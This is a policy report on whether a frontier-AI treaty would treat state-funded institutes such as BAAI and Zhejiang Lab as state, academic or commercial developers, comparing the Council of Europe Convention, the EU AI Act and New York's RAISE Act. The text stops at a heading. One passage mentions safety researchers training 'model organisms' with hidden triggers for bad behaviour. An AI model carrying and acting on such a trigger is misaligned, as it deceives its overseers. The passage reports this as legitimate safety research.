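# State-Funded Research Institutes as Frontier AI Developers and How a Treaty Would Classify Them

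## What these institutes are and why a treaty would have to classify them

Companies train most of the best-known large AI models, but some come from research institutes that governments founded or fund. In China the prominent ones are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab, and other countries have similar bodies. In this report, a state-funded research institute is a research body that a national, provincial or city government founded or mainly funds, whatever its legal form.

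These institutes are hard to classify in an international treaty on AI. Rules on technology often exempt governments' own security work, give scientists some latitude, and place most of the duties to test and report on companies. An institute set up by a city government, with academics doing much of the research and technology firms among its backers, has some claim to each kind of treatment. A treaty might cover the institute's models in full or not at all, depending on how it classifies the institute.

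### Three kinds of developer

A company laboratory belongs to a business and works towards products or paid access to its models. OpenAI and Anthropic are American examples; DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are Chinese ones. A university group consists of academics and their students, who rely largely on grants and publish their findings. A state-funded research institute shares features with both. Like a company, it can hire full-time engineers and buy computing power on a scale that most university groups cannot. Like a university group, it does not have to make a profit for shareholders.

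Public money does not separate the three cleanly. Tsinghua University in Beijing is a state university, but private Chinese firms draw on public funds too. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by the US think tank, describes an $8.2 billion state-led fund for AI start-ups and vouchers for subsidised computing. Political influence does not separate them cleanly either. Private companies dominate Chinese AI, according to The Irish Times, but the Communist Party keeps their pursuit of profit subordinate to its policy goals. A treaty that defined "state developer" by public money or party influence could therefore also cover much of the private sector.

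RAND handled this by adding a category. Its chart of the Chinese AI industry sorts research organisations into commercial (Alibaba's DAMO Academy), academic (Tsinghua and Zhejiang University) and public (Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab). It sorts makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, into start-ups, big technology firms and a public group, with a BAAI model as the only public example. Unlike a category in a chart, a category in a treaty carries duties or exemptions, so a "public" category would help only once the parties had agreed which ones applied to it.

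China's science ministry and the Beijing city government established BAAI in November 2018. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) lists Peking University, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences among its backers, along with the companies Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi. One of BAAI's main early programmes paid leading researchers to work on projects they chose, except on subjects in an unpublished list of exclusions. Only four of the first 65 people accepted into the programme worked in the private sector. BAAI's best-known model is WuDao, which it presented in 2021.

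Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020. RAND counts it among China's public research bodies and notes that local governments "from Shanghai to Shenzhen" have set up state-backed laboratories to speed up research and develop talent. The laboratory is known for InternLM, a family of language models whose trained parameters it publishes.

Zhejiang Lab was founded in 2017 and is based in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province. The provincial government funds it as a non-profit institution, according to the law firm Zhong Lun, which advised the lab on the release of its model GeoGPT. GeoGPT is a model for the earth sciences that searches geological data, extracts information from papers and helps draw geological maps. Zhong Lun, a paid adviser, counted over 40,000 scientists in 135 countries as GeoGPT users by July 2025.

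Comparable bodies elsewhere include the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models, and the Swiss public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, which released the model Apertus in 2025.

### Frontier models, open weights and exemptions

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model close to the most capable of its time. Applying this definition requires a way to measure models. One option is to rank them by their test scores. Another is to set a compute threshold, a rule that applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Thresholds have a practical advantage because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, but can't test the model until it exists. The two measures can give different results for a derivative model, which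 a developer makes by training another's published model a little further. Such a model may be strong although its maker used little computation. The choice of measure matters for classification because a treaty limited to frontier models would not cover an institute, whatever its label, if its models fell short on that measure.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model, though the training data and code may stay private. People often call such models open source, but The Irish Times considers the term imprecise for DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi because users never see the training data. Proprietary models such as ChatGPT stay on the company's servers, and the company can cut off access at any time. A developer can't do this once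 it has published a model's weights, so a research institute's open-weight model can end up in a commercial product or a weapons programme without the institute doing anything further.

Treaties and laws can exempt AI systems based on who owns or runs them, or on what they are for. An owner-based exemption for all government-operated systems would cover a tax office's chatbot as well as an army's targeting software. A use-based exemption for national defence would cover a private company's model inside a missile-warning system, but not the tax office's chatbot.

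A research exemption covers scientific research, or work done before a model becomes available to others. If drafters exempt research bodies, a university keeps its exemption whatever it does with the model. If they instead exempt research activity, the university may lose the exemption once it puts the weights online.

### One institute under three imagined treaties

A hypothetical institute much like BAAI could accurately be called a state body, an academic one or a commercial one. A city government founded it, most of its senior researchers are academics, and some of the companies that back it build products on the models it releases. Three hypothetical treaties could apply to it, each regulating the training of large models and differing only in whom it exempts. For now, this example assumes that the institute's label decides whether it is exempt, and that nobody examines the facts behind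 the label.

| Label given to the institute | Treaty that exempts government systems | Treaty that exempts research bodies | Treaty that binds only commercial providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Free | Bound | Free |
| Academic | Bound | Free | Free |
| Commercial | Bound | Bound | Bound |

An institute classified as a state body is exempt from a treaty that exempts governments but bound by one that exempts research, and the reverse is true of an institute classified as academic. Only a treaty aimed at commercial providers treats both the same way, because both classifications imply that the institute sells nothing.

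So a government that cares about whether a treaty covers its institute cannot have a fixed view of what the institute is. Suppose China wants BAAI outside a treaty and the United States wants it inside. If the treaty exempted government bodies, Chinese negotiators would stress the role of the science ministry and the city government, and the Americans would point to the professors and to Baidu. If it exempted research instead, China would stress the professors and the Americans would stress the ministry, although nothing about BAAI had changed. The roles would reverse if the dispute were over one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

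The order of drafting matters for the same reason. If negotiators define "state", "research" and "commercial" before they write the exemptions, they do not know which definitions will help them, which probably makes honest definitions more likely. Once the exemptions are written, negotiators can work out how each definition would affect each institute.

The commercial label looks like the worst one in the table only because all three treaties chosen focus on companies, so it binds the institute in every column. A different treaty might require each state to make declarations, or formal reports, of its own AI sites and large training runs and to admit foreign inspectors to them, while companies answered only to their national regulator. Under that treaty, a government that disliked inspectors would have a strong reason to describe its institute as a business.

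An exemption can also change who does the work. If government systems were exempt and BAAI counted as a government body, a company that wanted to avoid the treaty could hand a sensitive training run to a partner institute and receive the weights afterwards. It is hard to guess how often this would happen, and a company might not want to give up control of its best model. Still, RAND's chart shows that most Chinese foundation models come from private firms, so the exemption might matter less for what the public institutes build today than for the work that companies could move into them.

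A treaty need not rely on a developer's label. It could classify a model by whether it is on sale or its weights are public, regardless of who owns the developer. Universities, companies and state institutes would then be judged by the same criteria. Developers would have less to gain from arguing over labels, but there would be new disputes about what counts as a sale or a release, and governments would have to be persuaded to give up exemptions based only on state ownership.

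### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty in force specifies whether a state-funded research institute counts as a state, academic or commercial developer of AI. Two diplomatic processes from 2026 could eventually produce a text that would have to classify these institutes.

In September 2026 the United States and China held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) gives the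 same date and reports that the leaders also agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

It is only partly clear what happened between the US and China in November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next Trump–Xi meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use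 AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement after the talks included that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue in November, and it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place on its own or the summit replaced it. Trump and Xi are expected to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

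The two subjects on this agenda differ in how much they depend on classification. A rule that humans must take part in major military decisions concerns use, so it would apply equally to a model from BAAI and a model from OpenAI once an army put either into service. An exchange on testing before release concerns developers, so each government would have to decide whose models to discuss. The American side would present its companies' testing practices. China could include its public institutes, or leave them out by describing them as academic bodies that release research. Nothing public shows that negotiators have reached this question.

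The other process is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Other countries signed later, including Brunei, Togo, Sudan and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The number of founding members reached 38.

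China was the first of them to ratify, its foreign ministry's spokesman said in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Kazakov (2026) reports in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that the Russian government accepted the agreement in November. It is less certain when the agreement itself takes effect, because Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives the date 26 November 2026 for both the agreement and the Russian decree that accepted it.

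The published summaries of the WAICO agreement describe an organisation for cooperation and mention no duties for AI developers, so there was probably little reason to classify them. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, a report from the organisation's first summit in Beijing, notes that the agreement also aims to help developing countries shape governance rules and technical standards, and a standard for developers would need to define whom it covers. However, no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29 signatories, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, so a definition of "research institute" agreed in Shanghai would not bind the United States.

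## The case that they are state developers

On this view, an institute such as BAAI or Zhejiang Lab belongs to the government because a ministry or city founded it, public money keeps it running, and officials set its mission and can change it. The state should therefore answer for the institute's models as it would for software written inside a ministry. The power to change the mission matters most for a treaty. If officials can turn an open research laboratory into a military one by instruction, a treaty that classified the laboratory by its current work would soon be out of date.

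Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) that China's leaders treat artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human abilities) as a national project. Under what they call the "new national system", he writes, the state mobilises public institutions, elite laboratories and firms together. His main example of an institute is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 under the guidance of the city's Party committee and government, with backing from the science and education ministries and with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners.

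Johnson's evidence of state direction consists mostly of plans and incentives. In 2023 Beijing's city government adopted measures to pool computing power, create open training datasets and fund research on large models. Anhui province co-hosted a competition whose winners could receive subsidies, some worth millions of dollars, if they set up locally. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate the development of general and industry-specific models. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an AI plan with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. This is good evidence that the government sets a direction and pays those who follow it, but weaker evidence that it gives laboratories orders. Johnson does not mention BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory or Zhejiang Lab either, so how well his account applies to them depends on how closely they resemble BIGAI.

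The US Commerce Department makes a narrower claim. In March 2025 it put BAAI on its Entity List of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the reason was that BAAI and a Beijing company had sought American goods in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The department objected to BAAI's activities and did not mention who founded it. It listed subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur in the same rule, also for military work. Its position therefore supports the state-developer view only in part. BAAI disputes the state label, and called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

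Neither Johnson nor the department proposes a treaty rule, and holding a state responsible for an institute it backs requires a legal basis. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority, and private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A treaty can set a different rule, as the Council of Europe's treaty on AI does.

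### Public authorities in the Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of European states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the Convention to AI activities by "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf".

The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) defines a public authority as any entity of public law at any level, including regional, municipal and independent public bodies, as well as private persons who exercise official authority. The clause also covers private bodies that a public authority contracts with or directs to act. The report does not bind interpreters of the treaty, but it records what the drafters meant.

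This definition depends on an institute's legal form and official powers, not on who funds it. China is not a party, but its institutes show how the definition would work. Under Chinese law, a public institution (*shiye danwei*) is a non-profit body that the state sets up with state assets. An institute with that status would probably be a public authority, even if a city founded it and the central government had no part in it. If an institute were legally private, as BAAI claims to be, Article 3(1)(a) would cover only work it did on an authority's behalf. That would include building a model to process welfare claims under a city contract, but probably not work funded by a grant that let researchers choose their own projects, like the grants in BAAI's early programme. One institute could therefore be a state developer for one model and a private developer for another.

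Article 3(1)(b) sets a looser rule for all other private actors. A party must address the risks from their activities, but it may choose how. It must declare either that it will apply the Convention's main chapters to them or that it will take "other appropriate measures", which the drafters say can include voluntary ones. A party can change its declaration at any time.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations on private actors. Norway will apply the convention's main chapters to them, while Ukraine will take other measures. The European Union will apply the chapters through its AI Act to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Classifying an institute as "state" would therefore change little in Norway but could change a good deal in Ukraine.

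The Convention's duties are broad. Parties must protect human rights, provide for transparency and oversight, and make sure that someone is accountable for harm. Within two years of joining, they must also report on what they have done. Under Article 16, their measures must require testing, where appropriate, before an AI system first becomes available for use and after any significant change to it. Classifying BAAI as a public authority would oblige China to supervise the institute and, where appropriate, have its systems tested before release. It would not limit the size of the models the institute could train, because the Convention contains no compute threshold.

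Article 33 would treat China and the United States differently. It lets a federal country reserve the right to take on obligations in line with its division of powers, as long as the Convention binds the central government. The United States could use this clause to limit its obligations for laboratories that belong to individual American states, including those at state universities. China is not a federation, so it could not use the clause for institutes that belong to its cities and provinces.

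All of this is hypothetical because the Convention is not in force. It would take effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026 the treaty database showed 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, suggests that ratification is slow because domestic approval takes time and because entry into force would start the work of a conference of the parties, which would interpret the treaty and monitor how governments carry it out. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only after entry into force, if invited with the consent of every party.

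### Defence work and the state label

The Convention and the EU's AI Act both exempt security and defence work based on its purpose, but neither exempts all government systems.

Article 3(2) of the Convention allows a party not to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. According to the explanatory report, this exemption applies whatever type of entity does the work, but only to the extent that the work concerns national security. The treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether. The drafters took that wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit.

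Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of entity is involved. The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion narrower than the Convention's. If a public institute built a system and supplied it to both an army and hospitals, the AI Act would require the institute to meet the provider's duties for the whole system, because the system's purpose is not exclusively military. The army's own use would still be outside the law. The Convention would cover the institute's work for the hospitals but not its work for the army. A private company that supplied the same system to the same customers would get the same exclusions.

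So neither text exempts an institute just because it belongs to the state, but both exempt work done for defence, which is a problem for the state-developer view. The Commerce Department's allegation that BAAI built models for defence is among the strongest reasons for treating the institute as an arm of the state. But if the allegation is true, a future treaty that copied Article 3(4) wouldn't cover those models. Even if the United States established that BAAI is an arm of the state, the treaty would give it no say over the work that worried it.

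The power to redirect an institute makes this worse. A government that wanted to keep a training run out of the treaty could give the run a national-security purpose, and an institute under its command would have to comply. A company offered a contract for the same run might refuse, or might want to sell the model to civilian customers as well. The more control a state has over its institute, the more easily it can move the institute's work into the exemption. Much would then depend on who checks whether the stated purpose is true. The Convention requires each party to have an independent oversight mechanism, but that mechanism is national and oversees only compliance with the Convention's obligations.

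### Public funding and command

The funding premise is the weakest part of the case. Most universities depend on public money, but this doesn't mean that a ministry directs their laboratories. If public funding were enough to make a model a state product, Apertus, the model from ETH Zurich and EPFL, would be as much a product of the Swiss state as software a federal office ordered.

An institution's legal form does not prove that the government directs its work either. Both Swiss universities are autonomous institutions under public law, so they would probably count as public authorities under the Convention even if the government had no say in Apertus. That does little harm in a treaty that mainly requires supervision. But if a treaty sent foreign inspectors to every state laboratory, the same definition could open every public university with a large computing cluster to inspection, which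 governments would be unlikely to accept.

A test based on national coordination, the centre of Johnson's account, has the opposite problem because, like public money and party influence, it would cover much of the private sector. Johnson includes Alibaba and ByteDance, which the state expects to put breakthroughs to use on a large scale, and he cites an official summary of a 2025 Politburo session that calls for an innovation system led by enterprises. Some American negotiators might be content with such a broad test. Their Chinese counterparts could answer that US companies with defence contracts also serve a national effort. By that argument, the test would cover most of the world's leading developers.

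A better test would be whether officials can appoint and dismiss the director, order or stop a particular training run, and decide whether to publish the weights. A government with these powers controls the institute even if companies pay most of the bills, and without them it is closer to a patron. The public case probably relies so heavily on founding documents and budgets because they are easier to find than evidence about these powers.

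### Binding the state's own laboratories first

Defenders of the state-developer label can accept that it is imperfect and still want it, because they think a treaty should begin with states' own laboratories. A government can make firmer promises about a body it runs than about a company that may go to court. It can order its institute to disclose a training run without passing a law for the whole private sector. Arms-control treaties likewise start with governments' own weapons. The Convention similarly binds public authorities directly and most private actors through measures that each government chooses. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links this difference to the treaty's origin in the Council of Europe. Under such a treaty, an institute that accepted the state label would take on more duties than it escaped, at least for its civilian work.

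That order has critics. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the Convention does not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the Convention's exemptions, including those for most private-sector activity, to limit its effect. The objection has more force for frontier models, because private firms build most of them. A treaty that began with state laboratories would bind BAAI and the US Department of Energy's laboratories but not DeepSeek or OpenAI. It could still be a useful trial, because two governments could work out how to declare and check training runs at a few sites before doing so at companies.

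The comparison with arms control also depends on the treaty covering military work, because arms-control treaties bind governments' military programmes, which Article 3(4) and the AI Act exclude. If a treaty started with state laboratories but copied those exclusions, it would cover an institute's geological and language models but miss any models the institute built for the army. For the state label to be useful, drafters would have to keep defence inside the treaty for at least a few duties, such as declaring that a very large training run had taken place, and let governments withhold details of the model's purpose.

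## The case that they are academic research bodies

On this view, what the institutes do matters more than who founded them. They publish papers, host conferences, train young researchers and take on problems that may never lead to a product, so a treaty should give them whatever latitude it gives universities.

BAAI's chair, Huang Tiejun, made this case in a Beijing News interview that Peking University (2025) summarised. He said that technology advances through material resources and repeated trial and error, whereas science needs original ideas. He described BAAI's task as the scientific "0-to-1" step, "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", and called the companies that grow out of the institute a by-product. BAAI described itself in similar terms when it protested against its American listing.

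BAAI's record gives some support to the view that these institutes are academic research bodies. Leiphone's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the institute's annual conference, notes that *Nature* published BAAI's work on Emu3, a model that handles text, images and video, in January 2026. *Science* published a study of memory and sleep that used BAAI's brain-signal model, Brainμ, to analyse data. The conference is also partly an academic meeting. Liu (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, counted more than 200 experts, 40 company founders and executives, and 25 seminars over two days in June 2026. But papers and conferences do not distinguish an institute from a company. Google DeepMind, a company, published its protein-structure model AlphaFold in a journal, and two of the model's developers won a Nobel Prize for it.

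Defenders add that a test based on public founders and public money would also cover state universities such as Tsinghua. That counts against the test, but it does not show that BAAI is a university.

Huang's description makes that harder to show. If BAAI does what universities can't, an exemption written for universities may not fit it. Universities can't train very large models, for example, and a treaty on frontier AI would be about such training runs.

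### Two exemptions in the EU's AI Act

Treaty drafters could borrow the research exemptions in the EU's AI Act. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that were specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment left the wording of Article 2(6) unchanged.

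Putting a system into service means supplying it directly to a user for first use, or using it oneself. An institute could therefore run a qualifying model in its own laboratories or give it to a research partner, but it could not rely on Article 2(6) to publish the model. Wernick and Meding (2025) point out in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the exemption does not cover placing a model on the market, and that even a free upload to a site such as Hugging Face may count as doing so. Whether it does depends partly on what the Act means by commercial activity.

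A general-purpose model would probably fail the test even before release. The Act defines such a model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many applications, which is hard to reconcile with a sole purpose. Recital 25, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, adds that any other AI system that "may be used" for research remains subject to the Act (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a chatbot is not exempt just because chemists use it.

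*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a narrow reading of the exemption in Article 2(6). On this reading, it would cover only models custom-built for research that is not product-oriented, and work to enhance or scale AI capabilities could count as product-oriented. If Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a stronger InternLM, the training run might then fall outside the exemption from the start, even if the laboratory never charged for the model.

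Recital 109 is more helpful to the institutes. As Wernick and Meding read it, people who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific purposes are exempt from the duties of model providers. But recitals are not legally binding, and it is unclear whether an institute that publishes a model for anyone to use is still developing it for science.

Article 2(8) has no purpose test. It excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption would cover a general-purpose model while an institute or a company was training and testing it, so BAAI would not need the academic label here. It would end when the institute published the model, or possibly earlier, when its staff began using a system built on the model for its intended purpose. Pistillo considers it unclear how much of the work before then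 is exempt, since development includes planning, the main training run and later fine-tuning.

Some duties still apply during that period. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce those risks, and the EU's code of practice extends this to development before release. The European Commission also recognises in a question-and-answer paper that certain duties relate to the development stage, according to a news item on the legal database Lexis+. An institute that planned to release a very large model in the EU would therefore have to consider the Act before release.

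Neither exemption is clearly defined. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* notes that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both articles, especially for pre-clinical research and product development. Guidance on those subjects would help makers of medical software more than it would help an institute that trains language models.

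### The Council of Europe's test

Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

This test suits a general-purpose model better than Article 2(6) does because it has no sole-purpose condition. It also does not depend on the institute's label, so under this treaty a public institute could count as a public authority and a state developer and still do exempt research.

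The exemption ends when the institute makes the system available, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report expects released systems to comply in principle with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". An institute that planned to release a system would therefore need to keep records of its data and design choices from the start. The report adds that the exemption does not affect the exchange of information between parties about risks that arise in research. A treaty on frontier models could include a similar clause, so that a government whose institute found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model would still tell the other parties.

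### New York's list

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulates developers of frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Section 1426* (New York State Senate, 2026) exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they are engaging in academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium.

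BAAI would not qualify for the exemption, because it is neither an accredited university nor in New York. Neither would Tsinghua or ETH Zurich. Cornell would, and releasing a model would not in itself end its exemption under the Act. Cornell could probably publish a general-purpose model and stay exempt as long as publishing counted as academic research, but not if it went into business with the model.

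Empire AI is the closest thing in the Act to a state-funded research institute, and the legislature exempted it by name, without the condition about academic research. A treaty could do the same with an annex of exempt institutes. The parties would have to bargain over each entry, with China perhaps proposing BAAI and the United States its national laboratories. The annex would classify the listed bodies without a definition of "research institute", but it would also exempt any model they later trained.

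The RAISE Act's size thresholds limit the harm its university exemption could do. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has a separate category for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Most institutes would fall below both thresholds and need no exemption. California's comparable law has no university exemption, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but the difference may matter little in practice because few universities could afford a training run of that size.

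### One science model from training to release

Suppose that a public institute in an EU country where the Convention is in force builds a model much like BAAI's Brainμ. Brainμ converts recordings of brain activity from people, macaques and mice into a common format so that researchers can analyse them together, and Leiphone reports that it could also help to screen for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The institute trains its model on existing recordings, tests it and uses it in its own laboratory for a paper, and then publishes the weights for anyone to use.

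| Step | EU AI Act | Council of Europe Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing on existing recordings | Exempt under Article 2(8) | Exempt under Article 3(3) |
| In-house use to analyse data for a paper | Exempt under Article 2(6) if science is the model's only purpose | Probably exempt, since nobody outside can use the model |
| Publication of the weights | Article 2(6) does not cover it, and Article 2(8) ends if it counts as placing on the market | Exemption ends, and the model's earlier design and development come into scope |

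If the institute loses the exemption under the AI Act, it does not automatically take on heavy duties. Most of these duties apply to general-purpose models and to high-risk systems, which include some medical devices. A model that only reads brain signals is probably not general-purpose. Wernick and Meding suggest that the Act could also be read as not applying to the release of a high-risk *model*, as opposed to a complete system. If the institute published only the weights, it might have few duties. If it added a website where visitors could upload a brain scan and receive a diagnosis, it would be offering a system, probably a high-risk one.

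The exemptions could also stop applying before publication. If the institute tried the model on hospital patients and doctors acted on the results, Article 2(8) would not cover the trial, because that exemption excludes real-world testing of high-risk systems. Article 3(3) probably would not cover it either, since a wrong result could affect a patient's rights. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about medical AI, describes how a developer might try to hide the move to real-world testing, for example by feeding live data into a supposedly simulated environment.

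If the same institute trained a general-purpose language model, the training would still be exempt under Article 2(8), but in-house use would probably not meet the sole-purpose test. Under Recital 97, the institute might still avoid the duties of a general-purpose model provider if the use was purely internal, was not essential to a product or service for others, and did not affect anyone's rights. Once the institute published the model, those duties could apply even if its staff had only used it for science.

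### A training run of any size

The AI Act and the Convention mainly cover what happens when people use AI systems, so it makes sense for them to leave most work before release alone. If a treaty to limit training copied Article 2(8) or Article 3(3), it would exempt the activity it was meant to limit, for OpenAI as much as for BAAI, because developers train a model before they release it.

An exemption copied from Article 2(6) would be narrower, but it would still set no limit on computation, since none of the exemptions in the AI Act or the Convention does. An institute could train a model of any size, describe it as a scientific instrument and keep it in-house. The model would still pose a risk, because someone could steal its weights or the institute could use it to help build a more capable one. The period before release can also be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available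 internally for six months before the public did.

Companies would also have a reason to use the exemption. *Red Teaming AI Policy (2025)* warns that firms could try to get round the AI Act by restructuring their work to fit its scientific research exemption. One way to do this would be to hand a training run to a partner institute.

The institutes' success makes it hard for them to claim science as their "sole purpose". Leiphone reports that BAAI has released more than 200 open models, with over a billion downloads in total, and has incubated start-ups. Many of the downloads may be academic, and some are probably repeats by automated software. But an institute cannot know why people downloaded its models a billion times, so it could not truthfully tell an inspector that they served only science.

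### Room for basic and safety research

Defenders reply that a narrow exemption also has drawbacks. Kostov (2026) argues that even the AI Act's full exclusion of scientific research seems insufficient to protect scientific freedom, because it separates purely scientific work from more product-oriented research. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models, so a researcher who follows the norms of the field may have the same duties as Google. Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations first, but expect cautious legal departments to stop some publications.

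Safety research strengthens the reply. Researchers sometimes train "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a specific fault, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and then check whether standard safety training removes it. Others train small models to work out what the internal parts of a network compute. Pistillo treats both kinds of research as good candidates for Article 2(6), because researchers do them under controlled conditions and seldom aim to improve a product. A treaty that restricted all training would also restrict this work.

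Pistillo also suggests a possible model for a size limit in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which eases its rules for scientific research that uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. The AI equivalent could be a yearly computation allowance for each institute, which would stop institutes from avoiding the limit by splitting one large run into several small ones. It would probably not restrict most of the safety work described above. One of Pistillo's examples is a set of OpenAI models with an architecture similar to GPT-2's, which is now largely outdated.

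How a treaty counted computation would matter more than the limit it set. The RAISE Act adds the original training run to any later modifications, so a safety team that fine-tuned a frontier model would exceed the limit before doing any work of its own. If a treaty counted only the new computation, the team could work freely, but an institute could also use the allowance to make another developer's frontier model stronger. The treaty would therefore need to limit the purpose of the computation as well as the amount.

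Wernick and Meding accept limits of that kind. They would let researchers label a release as intended for research or restrict its use through a licence, although they doubt how far this would protect researchers legally. They do not want commercial developers to use the research exceptions to escape their duties, and they agree that scientific freedom should not prevail where it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. But a licence cannot physically stop anyone who has the weights from misusing them. For a powerful model, an exemption that ended at release would protect other countries better than one that continued on condition that users followed the licence.

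The hardest case is basic research that needs a very large run. Pistillo cites CERN's Large Hadron Collider as proof that science with no product in view can be enormous, and EU data-protection law describes scientific research without limiting its size. But CERN is an intergovernmental organisation whose member states approve its budget and oversee its work. It is a better precedent for allowing a very large scientific run with a declaration and foreign observers than for exempting the run because an academic body is in charge.

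## The case that they are commercial developers

Most research exemptions end when a developer releases its model, and the case for treating institutes as commercial developers applies from that point. It depends on how a model reaches its users, with little weight given to who founded the developer or why. On this view, an institute that offers a model to the public, licenses it to businesses or seeds the companies that sell it is acting in the market, so a treaty should give it the duties of a company. Nobody seems to have proposed this as a treaty rule for research institutes, but it follows the logic of product law. Whoever puts a toy on the market has to make sure it is safe, and the EU has already applied that logic to AI.

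### Commercial activity in EU law

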